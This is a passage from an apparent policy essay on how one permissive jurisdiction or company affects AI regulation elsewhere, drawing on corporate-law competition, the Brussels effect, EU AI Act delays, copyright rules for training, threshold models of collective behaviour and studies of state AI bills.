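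An honest mistake can also start a race. One firm offers the feature because it wrongly thinks it is safe. Its rivals know it is unsafe but offer it too, because refusing would leave them with a payoff of 1.

### What happened to company law

Ralph Winter replied to Cary in 1977 that if a state's law lets managers enrich themselves, investors will pay less for the shares of companies registered there. Capital will then cost those companies more, and they will fall behind until they fail or somebody takes them over and replaces the managers. Managers who see this coming will choose a state whose law suits shareholders, so states will compete towards the top. Cary and Winter agreed that states copy each other to keep companies, but they disagreed about the bottom right-hand cell of the table.

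Romano takes Winter's side and relies mainly on share prices. Eight studies measured how the market reacted when a company announced that it was moving its registration to another state, and all eight found gains, averaging 1.28%. That is strong evidence that investors liked the moves, but it doesn't cover companies that stayed where they were.

Romano's history of directors' liability is more direct evidence of how permissive rules spread. In 1985, when insurance for directors was already hard to get, the Delaware Supreme Court held a company's outside directors liable for approving a merger without informing themselves properly. Indiana, Delaware and Virginia each passed a different law to protect directors, and by 1987, 35 states had reduced directors' exposure to lawsuits. According to legislative records and lawyers' commentaries in a number of states, the purpose was to stop local companies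 from moving to Delaware. So by the followers' own account, competition between states spread the leniency. But most of them copied Delaware's law, which let a company's charter limit or remove directors' liability for carelessness. Indiana's law was more aggressive, and Romano argues that in a true race to the bottom, the other states would have copied that one.

Laws against hostile takeovers fit Cary better. More than 40 states have them, and outside Delaware, managers of a local company that was a target or expected to become one typically pushed for them. Managers lose their jobs in a takeover, so the markets Winter relied on stop restraining them when one threatens. Even on takeovers, Delaware acted late and its law was mild. In *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law*, Kahan and Kamar (2002) doubt that there is much of a race, since no state but Delaware earns enough from registrations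 to compete for them. Romano replies that the other states compete defensively, to keep the companies they have.

Nevada does compete by protecting managers, but its courts kept following Delaware's in putting shareholders first until the legislature passed a law to stop them in 2017. Bennett and colleagues compared Nevada companies with others over the two years before and after the law. Nevada companies lost more than 4% of their value, measured as Tobin's q, which compares a company's market value with the cost of replacing its assets. Large companies lost more than twice as much as small ones. Boards became less independent, and chief executives' pay rose further above that of their peers. The companies' environmental and social performance also got worse, although supporters of such laws hope that managers freed from shareholders will treat workers and the environment better.

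Investors reacted as Winter predicted, but managers didn't strengthen governance to win them back. Bennett and colleagues infer that insiders gained from the change. Few large companies wanted Nevada's law, which limited the damage. Eldar and Magnolfi (2020), in *Regulatory Competition and the Market for Corporate Law*, studied where companies registered between 1995 and 2013. Most companies disliked laws that shield managers, but Nevada grew because some small companies preferred its law. Eldar and Magnolfi estimated that Delaware would lose significant business if it adopted such laws.

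Delaware has since moved some way in that direction. In early 2024 a Delaware court struck down Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla, and Tesla moved to Texas that June. The Delaware legislature reversed three court decisions in 2024 and rewrote the rules for controlling shareholders in 2025, as Rock and Kahan (2026) describe in *The New Political Economy*. Before the 2025 law, a deal between a company and its controlling shareholder avoided strict court review only if both independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders approved it. Now either approval is enough, except when the controller is forcing out the other shareholders. Texas went further in some respects. It lets a public company require shareholders to own a minimum stake, which can be set as high as 3% of the stock, before they can sue on its behalf, according to Boies Schiller Flexner's *Catching Up on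 DExit*.

Economists disagree about what the 2025 law cost shareholders. *The Price of Delaware Corporate Law Reform* (Khoo and Tallarita, 2025) compared the 1,000 largest Delaware companies with the 1,000 largest registered elsewhere. When the bill became public, the Delaware companies lost 1.4% of their market value relative to the others, or about $700 billion. The drop was 2.3 percentage points larger in companies that give insiders extra votes. In *Did SB21's Changes to Delaware Corporate Law Harm Shareholders?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), two economists at the consultancy Charles River Associates found no difference. They looked only at S&P 500 companies, over five weeks, and acknowledged leaving out the usual controls for size and industry. Khoo and Tallarita's study is more careful, but it relies on a few days of trading, when unrelated news could have affected the kinds of company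 that register in Delaware.

Companies kept leaving Delaware after the law passed. Between January 2024 and July 2026, 33 public companies worth at least $250 million moved out of the state and five moved in, according to Analysis Group's *DExit Trends*. Twelve of the 33 left in the first half of 2026, and in six of those twelve, one shareholder held more than a third of the votes. Shareholders can still reject a move, as they did at Archer Aviation, where a move to Texas won only 31% support. In the same half-year, 87% of large newly listed companies were incorporated in Delaware, though the biggest, SpaceX, chose Texas. Governor Matt Meyer told Spotlight Delaware that the law "is working", citing growth in the number of companies registered in the state in 2025.

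Delaware seems to have loosened its law partly because outliers were taking its customers, as Cary would have expected. It is less certain whether shareholders are worse off. Reincorporation Tracker's *Cross-firm empirical evidence* finds no statistically significant share-price reaction to recent moves, whether on the day companies announced them or on the day of the outcome.

Even if Winter is entirely right about company law, his argument offers limited reassurance about AI. Romano's defence of competition assumes that company law has no significant spillovers, because managers and shareholders bear its costs. Investors can pay less for shares in a company whose managers might rob them, but they have much less reason to do so when an AI company's product harms people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders, unless those people can sue.

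### Stuck at the bottom

Pollution is a better comparison in that respect, since the people who breathe a factory's smoke often live outside the jurisdiction that licensed it. If the race argument is right, strict environmental rules should drive industry away. Abiri cites a 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, who concluded that the effects on competitiveness are generally small and that the rules can encourage cleaner technology. Abiri also cites Porter and van der Linde, who argued in 1995 that well-designed rules can prompt innovations that repay some or all of the cost of compliance. Abiri goes much further, crediting environmental standards with creating the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. If a lone refuser in the payoff table earns 2.9 instead of 1, and offering alongside its rival still earns 2, then refusing is the better reply to an outlier and the race never starts.

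Average effects may also be small because governments avoid strict rules in the industries that would leave, so researchers mostly observe rules that cost little. Critics of trade competition describe some countries as "stuck at the bottom" because they never raise their standards, even though they don't lower them.

The payoff table produces this result if the game starts in the bottom right-hand corner, where both governments have lax rules and each earns 2. A government that tightens its rules alone falls to 1, so neither does. Labour standards can get stuck in the same way. A government that depends on garment exports can keep its limits on working hours but never extend or enforce them, for fear that orders will go to the country next door. Someone who searches the statute books for falling standards will find none and may conclude that competition does no harm.

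Most jurisdictions began with few rules written for AI, so they often have little to repeal. Abiri argues that fear of losing the AI race already limits what legislators attempt at home and reduces international agreements to statements of principle. If so, a permissive outlier would do harm mainly by deterring its rivals from passing new laws.

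## The third view: large strict markets and public reaction contain an outlier

A race to the bottom requires companies that can easily leave a strict jurisdiction. An American company can move its registration from Delaware to Nevada with a shareholder vote, but it can't take its customers along. People who hold the third view therefore argue that a company with customers in a large, strict market must follow that market's rules or lose the sales, however lenient its own government is. They also expect that if a permissive outlier causes a scandal, the public will demand stricter rules, which will bind the outlier's rivals too.

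### The California and Brussels effects

The political scientist David Vogel popularised the term *California effect* in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. The best-known example is car exhaust, which California has often limited more strictly than other states. In the usual telling, carmakers build every car to California's standard because two designs cost more than one. Frankenreiter, in *The Missing "California Effect" in Data Privacy Law*, points out that Vogel's account was about politics. Carmakers that had to meet a strict standard in one place had a reason to lobby for it in others, where it would burden their competitors as well.

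In *Exporting Standards*, Bradford (2014) combines the two mechanisms and applies them to the European Union. In the *de facto Brussels effect*, companies adjust to EU rules to sell there and then follow the same rules worldwide, although no law requires it. In the *de jure Brussels effect*, other governments write similar rules into their own law, often because exporters who already comply ask them to. Neither effect depends on anyone admiring the rules. Bradford expects that when two equally large markets have different rules, companies will follow the stricter ones.

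### Bradford's five conditions

A strict jurisdiction has this power only under five conditions. One is a large market, because a company weighs the profit from selling there against the cost of complying. The market must make up a large share of that company's own sales. EU rules on recycling old cars affected Korean and Japanese carmakers but had little effect on American ones, which sold almost no cars in Europe. The largest AI developers sell worldwide, so the EU can influence them, but it has no such influence over Doctronic's prescription trial, which serves only patients in Utah.

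A large strict market also needs expert staff to enforce its rules and penalties large enough to deter violations. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators can fine companies up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue. But parts of the Act depend on technical standards that European standards bodies were late to write, so the EU has less enforcement capacity in practice than the Act provides.

The third condition is a preference for strict rules. Bradford attributes Europe's preference to a precautionary habit. EU officials may act on reasonable grounds for concern, while American regulators generally have to quantify a risk first. A government can displace an EU rule only by adopting a stricter one, so a lenient government has no way to compete. The EU does not shape other countries' rules this way where it has no strict rule of its own. The AI Act excludes military uses, for example, so it does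 not constrain a permissive outlier in military AI.

Fourth, the rules must apply to something that can't easily move, which Bradford calls an inelastic target. Consumers are inelastic and capital is elastic, so states that compete for company registrations can easily lose them. An AI developer can train a model in whichever country has the most convenient law, but it can't move German consumers to another country. Rules about what companies may sell to residents should therefore hold up better than rules about where and how they train.

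Even a market that meets these four conditions controls only what companies do within it. Its rules spread further if a company's conduct is *non-divisible*, meaning that the company can't sensibly follow different standards in different places. Sometimes the reason is legal. The EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001 after American authorities had cleared it, which ended the deal everywhere because two companies can't merge in one country and stay separate in another. Sometimes the reason is technical, as when Google struggled to isolate European users' data from everyone else's. Often it is economic, as when Dow Chemical brought all of its production into line with EU chemical rules to avoid running two processes. By contrast, film studios can easily code DVDs by region, and a company can pay different minimum wages in different countries.

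### Can a company sell two versions?

Suppose an AI product earns 100 in the EU and 200 elsewhere. Making it comply with EU rules costs 20, and the compliant version would earn 10 less outside the EU because it does less. If maintaining a second version costs 15, the company earns 270 by selling the compliant version everywhere and 265 by selling two versions, so it sells one. If a second version costs only 2, selling two earns 278, so the company sells both. If compliance costs more than 100, the company leaves the EU.

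Only the first of these outcomes is a Brussels effect, but in all three, Europeans don't get the version that breaks their rules. Containment therefore requires less than Bradford's theory does, because a practice can stay confined to lenient countries even if the strict rule never spreads to them.

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) argued that a second version of an AI product costs more if it has to diverge from the first early in development, which they call "early forking". A company can add or remove a label on AI-generated images at the end, but a rule about training data may require it to train and maintain two models. They expected the AI Act, then a draft, to change medical devices, some software for managing workers and some legal technology worldwide. They thought this less likely for credit scoring and government systems, which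 companies already tailor to each country. Nobody can check these predictions yet, because the EU has postponed most of the duties in question.

Data privacy offers a test of this view. In 2018, Google and Facebook announced that they would extend new privacy policies, written for the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), to users everywhere. Many people took this as proof of a Brussels effect. Frankenreiter tracked the privacy policies of 696 websites weekly from November 2017 to October 2019 and found that the two companies were exceptions. Most American services gave European users more protection than American users, and only a small minority adopted European standards globally. That minority seems to have cared more about reputation than about the cost of running two systems. Privacy policies show what companies promise, which may differ from what they do, but a company already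 giving Americans European-level protection would have had little reason to promise them less.

AI companies have split their markets too, usually by releasing a product late in Europe or not at all. The research institute GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, compared with the United States. Meta delayed or withheld the largest share, about 26% in the EU. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases to regulation, above all data protection law, and finds no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any. Every model the companies released publicly in the first five months of 2026 reached Europe without delay.

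A company can easily keep a model out of Europe, but it seldom wants to for long. Europe's longest wait for a model that was then the world's best was 71 days, for Claude 3 Opus, and only the web app was delayed. This supports the first four conditions, since Europe is evidently too big a market to abandon, but it gives less support to the fifth.

Withholding a product can also put pressure on the strict market. Google launched AI-written answers above its search results in the United States in May 2024, while European users continued to see ordinary search results. The think tank CEPA reported that many European policymakers suspected American companies of delaying launches to make a political point, while the companies said they were being prudent. In June 2026 Apple said that its new Siri AI assistant would not be available on iPhones and iPads in the EU. According to ABC News' *Apple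 and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026), Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires large platforms to give rivals equal access, and said that the European Commission had rejected its plan for an 18-month phase-in. A Commission spokesman replied that Apple had simply asked for an exemption and that nothing in the law barred the launch. The Commission will come under the competitive pressure that the second view predicts if European iPhone owners blame Brussels, but the rule will be easier to keep if they blame Apple.

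Companies can also redesign a product so that a rule no longer covers it. Bradford notes that when the EU restricted genetically modified crops, some American farmers switched entirely to EU-approved varieties because keeping two harvests apart was too costly. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) reports that some seed producers instead used radiation and chemicals to create crops that had similar qualities but fell outside the rules. Yew and colleagues expect similar manoeuvres around the AI Act, such as adding a human who nominally approves each output so that the system no longer counts as autonomous, though they had few documented cases to draw on in 2025.

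### Refusing access and reacting to scandal

A market contains an outlier directly when officials there block its product. Scandal takes longer to work, because the outlier's practice must first cause a harm that people can see and trace to it, and legislators who had ignored the subject must then take it up. The resulting rule also binds companies that had done nothing wrong.

A strict market and public reaction both played a part in the case of thalidomide, a sedative that West German and British doctors prescribed in the late 1950s. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve it without better safety data, which kept it off the American market. In 1961 doctors connected it with severe birth defects. The following year Congress made all drug companies prove that new medicines work, although the United States had escaped most of the damage.

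European lawmakers have reacted to AI companies in the same way. The 2024 AI Act banned the untargeted scraping of faces to build recognition databases, the practice that made Clearview AI notorious. In 2026, after a scandal over sexualised images made with xAI's chatbot Grok, lawmakers also banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. That ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

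Scandals do little to contain harm that has no obvious victim or culprit. If lending software turns down slightly too many applicants from one neighbourhood, no single refusal will make the news. Containing that kind of harm depends on rules that legislators wrote beforehand.

### Training in Japan, selling in Europe

Copyright is a hard case for containment because developers can easily move the disputed act. Training a model involves copying huge numbers of texts and images, which a developer can do in any country with a suitable data centre.

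Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act, in force since 2019, allows people to use works without permission if their purpose isn't to enjoy the content, and lists data analysis as an example. Companies may rely on it for commercial training, and copyright owners have no general right to opt out. The exception doesn't apply where the use would unreasonably harm the owner's interests. Japanese officials say this could include copying a database that its owner sells for this kind of analysis.

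The EU also allows commercial data mining, but lets copyright owners opt out. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must have a policy for respecting those opt-outs. In recital 106, part of the Act's introductory text, lawmakers wrote that this duty applies wherever the training took place, so that nobody gains an advantage in the EU by training under weaker copyright rules. In Bradford's terms, they tied the rule to sales to Europeans, which are inelastic, because training is elastic and can move to another country.

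The legal basis for applying the opt-outs worldwide is weaker than the economic incentive to do so. A recital helps judges interpret a law but creates no obligations, and a country's copyright law normally governs only copying done on its territory. But a developer that wanted to use opted-out works everywhere except in Europe would need to train a separate European model without them from the start, which is expensive. A large developer that plans to sell in Europe therefore has a reason to respect the opt-outs in all its training, while one with no such plans can train in Japan and ignore them.

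Other countries have not converged on either rule. Singapore's 2021 copyright law is close to Japan's. It covers commercial analysis and stops copyright owners from excluding it by contract, though the user needs lawful access to the works. The British government proposed an opt-out on the European model in December 2024, then backed away after musicians and writers protested. Australia's government ruled out a data-mining exception in October 2025, which is stricter than either rule. The White House said in its March 2026 policy framework that training on copyrighted works is lawful. That leaves the question to American judges, who faced more than 70 lawsuits by the end of 2025, according to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*.

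Those judges apply the American doctrine of fair use and have disagreed about training. In June 2025 one federal judge held that Anthropic could train on books it had bought but had no right to keep a library of pirated ones. Days later another ruled for Meta but warned that training without permission would often be illegal. Two European rulings in November 2025 had different implications for whether the place of training matters. In London, Getty Images had dropped its main claim against Stability AI because it couldn't show that the training took place in Britain, and the judge held that the finished model was not an infringing copy. A week later, a Munich court found OpenAI liable for song lyrics that its models had memorised and could reproduce. If other courts follow Munich, a developer will gain less by training abroad, because it can be liable for what its model contains when the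 model enters a strict market.

None of these governments copied recital 106. Only Singapore's law resembles Japan's, and the resemblance doesn't show that Singapore followed Japan. So far the EU's rule depends mostly on the size of its market.

### When strict jurisdictions loosen

The main objection to the third view is that a strict market restrains outliers only while it stays strict. Both the EU and the US federal government have recently moved toward looser rules.

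The original AI Act would have applied the duties for most high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit and policing, from 2 August 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July and delayed these duties until 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

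In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers explain that technical standards, national authorities and testing arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. They say they don't intend to lower the level of protection. The delay in standards is easy to confirm, since the standards bodies were unlikely to finish before late 2026. But the Commission could have issued its own interim specifications. It had also presented its wider package of changes as a way to save European businesses up to €5 billion by 2029, so competitiveness was a concern. Experts quoted in the University of Exeter's *EU's AI "guardrails" cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns* call the changes a "partial retreat".

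The amending law does not fit the pattern of a race to the bottom well. Parliament and the member states reinstated some obligations that the Commission had wanted to drop, and they kept August 2026 as the date when the Commission could begin enforcing the rules for general-purpose models. The same law includes the ban on intimate images, which followed a scandal. But it postpones rules that protect people who will mostly never know they needed the protection, and it gives employers and lenders 16 more months to install systems that regulators may later find hard to remove.

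Bradford wrote in 2014 that the main limits on the EU's regulatory power would come from growing disagreement among its own members. The Centre for European Reform's *If the "Brussels effect" fades in tech markets* likewise blames EU lawmakers for becoming overconfident in their influence and neglecting good regulatory practice.

In the United States, the strict jurisdictions are states, and the pressure on them comes from the federal government. In December 2025, five months after the Senate refused to ban state AI rules for ten years, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the commerce secretary to identify "onerous" ones. The order gives three main reasons: 50 sets of rules are hard on companies, especially start-ups; some states push developers to build ideological bias into their models;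 and some regulate beyond their own borders, which is an objection to the California effect.

An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs judges or Congress to agree. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes the order as an attempt to end the fragmentation through litigation instead of legislation. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to bar states from regulating the development of AI models or making developers liable for other people's misuse. States would keep authority over consumer protection and their own purchasing. Congress had not passed such a law by the spring. California kept its 2025 law on risk management by large developers, while Colorado delayed its broad AI law and faced calls to repeal it. The federal government could eventually use coercion to end state-level containment, much as state legislatures once stopped cities from restricting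 smoking.

### Proposals for a common floor

If strict jurisdictions can't be sure of holding out alone, they can try to agree on minimum rules. Each member could still set stricter rules of its own, whereas the White House proposed limits on how strict state laws can be. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, argues for federal baselines that states can build on, with room for local experiments.

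The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with a wider membership than the EU, has drawn up a binding convention on AI, human rights and democracy. The G7 runs a voluntary process on advanced AI through the OECD, while China prefers to work through the United Nations. The newest proposal comes from Britain, where Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on 30 November 2026 for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

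In the payoff table for the race, a floor helps if an outlier loses more than it gains by breaking it, which voluntary principles seldom ensure. The compact is attractive mainly because the G20 includes the United States and China, but agreement among so many governments could be close to what the most permissive of them already accepts. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. If other governments wait in the same way, each will be able to justify doing nothing until the rest have signed.

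### Four questions on which the views part

| Question | Experiment | Race to the bottom | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can one actor shift a norm? | Yes, if its results are good | Yes, if it takes business from its peers | Seldom, and a scandal may shift the norm against it |
| Why do rivals follow? | The results persuade them | Refusing costs them customers or investment | Few do, because they would lose a large strict market |
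| Are the outlier's results usable? | They must be, or nobody learns | It matters little, since rivals move before they arrive | Mainly when they are bad enough to cause alarm |
| Who bears the harm, and can others keep it out? | Mostly the outlier's own people | Often outsiders, who can't keep it out | Strict markets can refuse the product |

The answers can differ from one practice to the next, even for the same outlier.

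## Can one actor shift a norm? What studies of policies and behaviour found

Sociologists have a simple model of how one actor's decision spreads through a group. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978), each person in a crowd has a *threshold*, the number of others who must join a riot before that person will. Joining becomes less risky as the riot grows, because the police are less likely to arrest any one rioter. The threshold is the point at which the benefits of joining start to outweigh the drawbacks.

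Suppose 100 people are standing in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, the person with threshold 2 sees two and joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first rioter still breaks the window, but nobody else is willing to join a lone rioter, so the riot ends there. Granovetter imagines newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals in the first case and one troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same in both crowds. He concludes that it is risky to infer what people want from what their group did.

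The example of the 100 people could also apply to the 50 states deciding on AI prescriptions. If one state will follow a single example, another will follow two, and so on, the practice can spread from Utah to the whole country. If every other state wants to see at least two examples, Utah stays alone. Neither outcome would show whether the trial was a good idea or how the average state felt about it. The second state to allow AI prescriptions may matter as much as Utah, so Doctronic's talks with Arizona and Wyoming may be more important than the prospect of two more customers would suggest.

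The same result can occur without such a contrived gap. Suppose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25 out of 100. If their standard deviation is 12, the riot stops at about four people. If it is 13, the average person is just as reluctant, but nearly everyone joins, because slightly more people have very low thresholds and their joining is enough to bring in the next ones.

Granovetter's model can't distinguish learning from competitive pressure. One regulator may want to see five trials before trusting the results, while another waits until five neighbours have begun to attract its companies, and both have a threshold of five. The model also takes thresholds as given, but a scandal could raise everyone's at once.

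Real people don't always stick to their thresholds, so Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, reran the model with people who act against theirs about 3% of the time on average. In large groups, this made the outcome more predictable. They used an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2, the point where Granovetter's results flip. When 100 people always followed their thresholds, about a quarter of the simulated cascades reached nearly everyone and the rest failed. With a little randomness, practically all of them reached everyone, because eventually someone acted before their threshold was met and the cascade could continue. So if the members of a large group are already fairly willing to adopt a practice, the fact that it hasn't spread yet is weak evidence that it never will.

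In groups of ten, randomness made the outcomes barely more predictable. Roughly ten companies build the most advanced AI models. If the study's model fits them at all, the outcome depends heavily on which companies happen to be in the group, and a practice that spread among them once might not spread again.

### Experiments on groups

Granovetter's model shows what one actor could do, and experimenters have tested what small minorities do in practice. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, divided 194 online participants into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two people from a group saw the same picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They won money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Nobody could see the whole group, but every group soon settled on a single name. The researchers then added a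 few people who worked for them and kept pushing a different name.

In five of the groups, insiders promoting a new name made up less than 25% of participants, and by the last round an average of only 6% of the other participants were using it. In the other five groups, insiders made up between 25% and 31%, and most of the group adopted the new name every time. One of the successful groups had only one more insider than the failed group of the same size.

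Centola and colleagues say the 25% tipping point is not universal. Their model of how people choose names predicts a tipping point of about 24% in large groups, but only if people remember roughly as many past rounds as these participants did. The tipping point rises if people remember more rounds. Earlier researchers had proposed figures from 10% to 40%.

By this standard a single outlier cannot shift a norm, since one person in a group of 24 is only 4% of it. Reaching a quarter of the US states would take 13. The result differs from Granovetter's riot because the payoffs differ. Everyone in the naming game earns money by matching the next person they meet, so nobody gains by joining a lone dissenter. But a firm can gain a lot by being second to sell something its other rivals refuse to sell.

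The naming game is therefore a better guide to norms that are useful because everyone follows them, such as a common format for reporting AI accidents, than to norms of restraint. The insiders also had no more influence than anyone else and never gave up, whereas a leading AI company has far more influence than a small one and may drop a product that loses money.

The outlier's identity may matter as well as the number of outliers. In *Contagion and Differentiation in Unethical Behavior* (Gino, Ayal and Ariely, 2009), 141 Carnegie Mellon students had five minutes to solve up to 20 number puzzles, earning 50 cents for each one solved. The experimenter checked some students' answers. Others scored themselves, shredded their worksheets and kept what they said they had earned. They reported scores more than 50% higher than those of the students whose answers were checked.

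In the remaining sessions, students also scored themselves, but after about a minute an actor posing as one of them stood up, announced that he had solved everything, and left with the full $10. When he wore a plain T-shirt, 9 of the 37 students who saw him (24%) also claimed a perfect score. When he wore a University of Pittsburgh T-shirt, only 1 of 28 (4%) did. Students who saw the apparent outsider cheat claimed less on average than students who could cheat but had seen nobody do it. Both audiences saw him go unpunished, so a calculation about getting caught can't explain the difference. Gino and colleagues argue that people take their norms from members of their own group and distance themselves from outsiders who misbehave.

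In a second experiment, with 92 students, the actor only asked aloud whether it was OK to cheat, and the experimenter replied that they could do whatever they wanted. Students then cheated less, possibly because the question reminded them of their own standards.

If companies behave like these students, a safety rule weakens when a respected peer breaks it and may grow stronger when a firm the others already consider reckless breaks it. But the experiment is weak evidence for this, because it had only twelve sessions across four conditions and everyone in a session saw the same thing. Other researchers have accused Gino of fabricating data in several later papers, which Gino denies. Gino's co-authors have since begun to document where the data in their joint papers came from, and Many Co-Authors' *Paper #135* covers this one.

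Some evidence also comes from business. In an interview for *How one shady employee can poison the workplace* (Ben-Achour, 2018), Will Gerken of the University of Kentucky discussed a finance industry study he co-wrote, which found that misconduct can spread when an employee with a record of it joins a new team. The study looked at individuals working side by side, whereas a company deciding whether to copy a rival's product has lawyers, a board and customers to consider, and can watch the rival's sales.

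### Smoking rules in 675 cities

Governments also have lawyers and voters to consider, and they leave better records than companies do. Shipan and Volden studied every US city that had at least 50,000 people in 2000, covering the years 1975 to 2000. They recorded when each city first restricted smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, and young people's access to cigarettes. They used a separate measure for each of the four channels. The table shows how each measure changed a city's odds of adopting a rule in a given year, after controlling for factors such as income, education and the state's smoking rate.

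| Channel | What Shipan and Volden measured | Change in the odds when tested alone |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Share of the state's population already covered by other cities' rules | 49% higher for every 10 percentage points |
| Competition | Population of cities within 10 miles that lacked the rule, compared with the city's own | About 4% lower for each neighbour of equal size |
| Imitation | Whether the nearest bigger city had the rule | About three times as high |
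| Coercion | Whether the state had its own law, and whether that law barred local rules | 26% lower with a state law, 94% lower if the state barred local rules |

Imitation looks like the strongest of the first three channels, but much of its apparent effect was learning. A city whose bigger neighbour has a rule often has many other examples in its state to learn from. When Shipan and Volden included all four channels in one calculation, a bigger neighbour's rule raised the odds of adoption by about 60% instead of tripling them. The effects of learning and competition shrank by only a fifth and a quarter, respectively.

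Smaller cities did learn, but they were also the main ones to copy for other reasons. In a city of 50,000, the odds of adopting a rule were 59% higher if the nearest bigger city already had it. In a city of 500,000 they were 34% higher, and at about 1.2 million people the effect vanished. Larger cities responded more to the experience of the state as a whole, probably because they had more staff to study it.

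These increases are small in absolute terms. In a typical year, a city without a given rule had about a 1.5% chance of adopting it, and a 59% increase in the odds raises that to about 2.4%. One admired neighbour made adoption somewhat faster, but it remained slow and far from a cascade.

The measure of learning is also loose, because it counts how many people a rule already covered, not whether the rule worked. Officials who adopted a rule only because it was widespread, without reading any evaluations, would count as learners. Shipan and Volden defend the measure on the grounds that cities seldom repealed these rules and that later health research found them effective.

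Smoking rules also differ from permissive AI practices in that they restrict behaviour. A city may see a strict rule work elsewhere and still not adopt it for fear of losing trade. Learning from others and competing with them both favour adopting a permissive practice that seems to work, so such a practice should spread faster than a smoking rule did.

The competition result is still relevant to permissive outliers, because the neighbours without a smoking rule were the lax ones. They deterred cities from adopting a rule only slightly, and the effect disappeared in cities of about 150,000 people or more. That counts against the idea that one lax jurisdiction can keep others from adopting stricter rules, at least when they are competing for restaurant diners, who will drive ten miles at most. AI companies can move much further, so the finding may not apply to them.

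Shipan and Volden also describe a case in which the threat of coercion sped up local rule-making. North Carolina barred its localities from passing new smoking rules, but gave them three months before the ban took effect. They adopted 89 rules in that time, compared with 16 in all the time before. Federal efforts to stop state AI laws may be having a similar effect. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, reports that more than half the states had together enacted over 100 new AI laws in the current term by 1 July, although many of those states would have legislated anyway.

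### AI bills in the states

Researchers have started to study these AI laws much as Shipan and Volden studied smoking rules, and they disagree about whether states follow their neighbours. UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* counts 1,116 state AI bills introduced between 2020 and 2025, of which 175 became law. Its preliminary finding is that a state is significantly more likely to enact AI laws if neighbouring states have done so. *Regulating AI in State Governments* (2026) is a journal article about the security of AI systems that states themselves use. It compares states in pairs and finds that adoption depends on a state's economic capacity and the professionalism of its institutions, not on how close it is to other adopters.

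Both could be right, because they cover different sets of laws. If distance really doesn't matter, competition between neighbours becomes a less likely explanation.

*Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) shows how much of a state's activity on AI policy its own characteristics can explain. The study used 385 bills to look for the combinations of age, income, poverty and party that went with many bills or few. States with younger populations and Democratic-leaning voters introduced the most, as did richer states with Democratic governors. Republican-leaning states introduced fewer, and so did states with older and poorer populations. The study didn't test whether states also influence one another, so its results don't rule that out. But any study that claims to have found such influence has to show that similar states, such as Massachusetts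 and Connecticut, aren't acting alike simply because they share these characteristics.

Which state appears to lead also depends on whether one counts bills or laws. Consumer Federation of America (2025) found that California had the most active AI bills in 2025 but came twelfth in bills signed into law. Of the 219 signed that year, 136 came from states that Donald Trump won in 2024. Dawson, Desouza and colleagues (2025), in *How different states are approaching AI*, found that New York introduced the most bills and Texas passed the most. In *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), richer states had more failed bills and a higher failure rate. A researcher who assumes that the legislature with the most bills has the most influence may be looking at bills that never took effect.

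Wording is better evidence of copying than dates or maps. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,804 state and federal bills, introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, with three model bills. The Lawyers' Committee, a civil rights group, wrote one of the models. Workday, a human resources software company, reportedly developed another, and the third came from the American Legislative Exchange Council. A bill counted as highly similar if it closely matched at least ten of a model's sentences. Only 12 bills were highly similar to the Lawyers' Committee's model, nine to Workday's and four to the council's.

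Workday's bill is the closest example in these studies of a firm with commercial interests trying to shift a norm. Three bills resembled it in 2023, five in 2024 and one in the first months of 2025. Journalists at The Record reported on the company's role in 2024. Pham and colleagues think the coverage and the opposition to the bill may have contributed to the drop, though a few months of data can't establish that.

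Low counts don't prove that states work independently, since a legislator can borrow an idea and rewrite every sentence. A Connecticut bill that The Record had judged similar to Workday's did not meet the ten-sentence test. The comparison also used only the three templates, so it would have missed text that one state copied directly from another.

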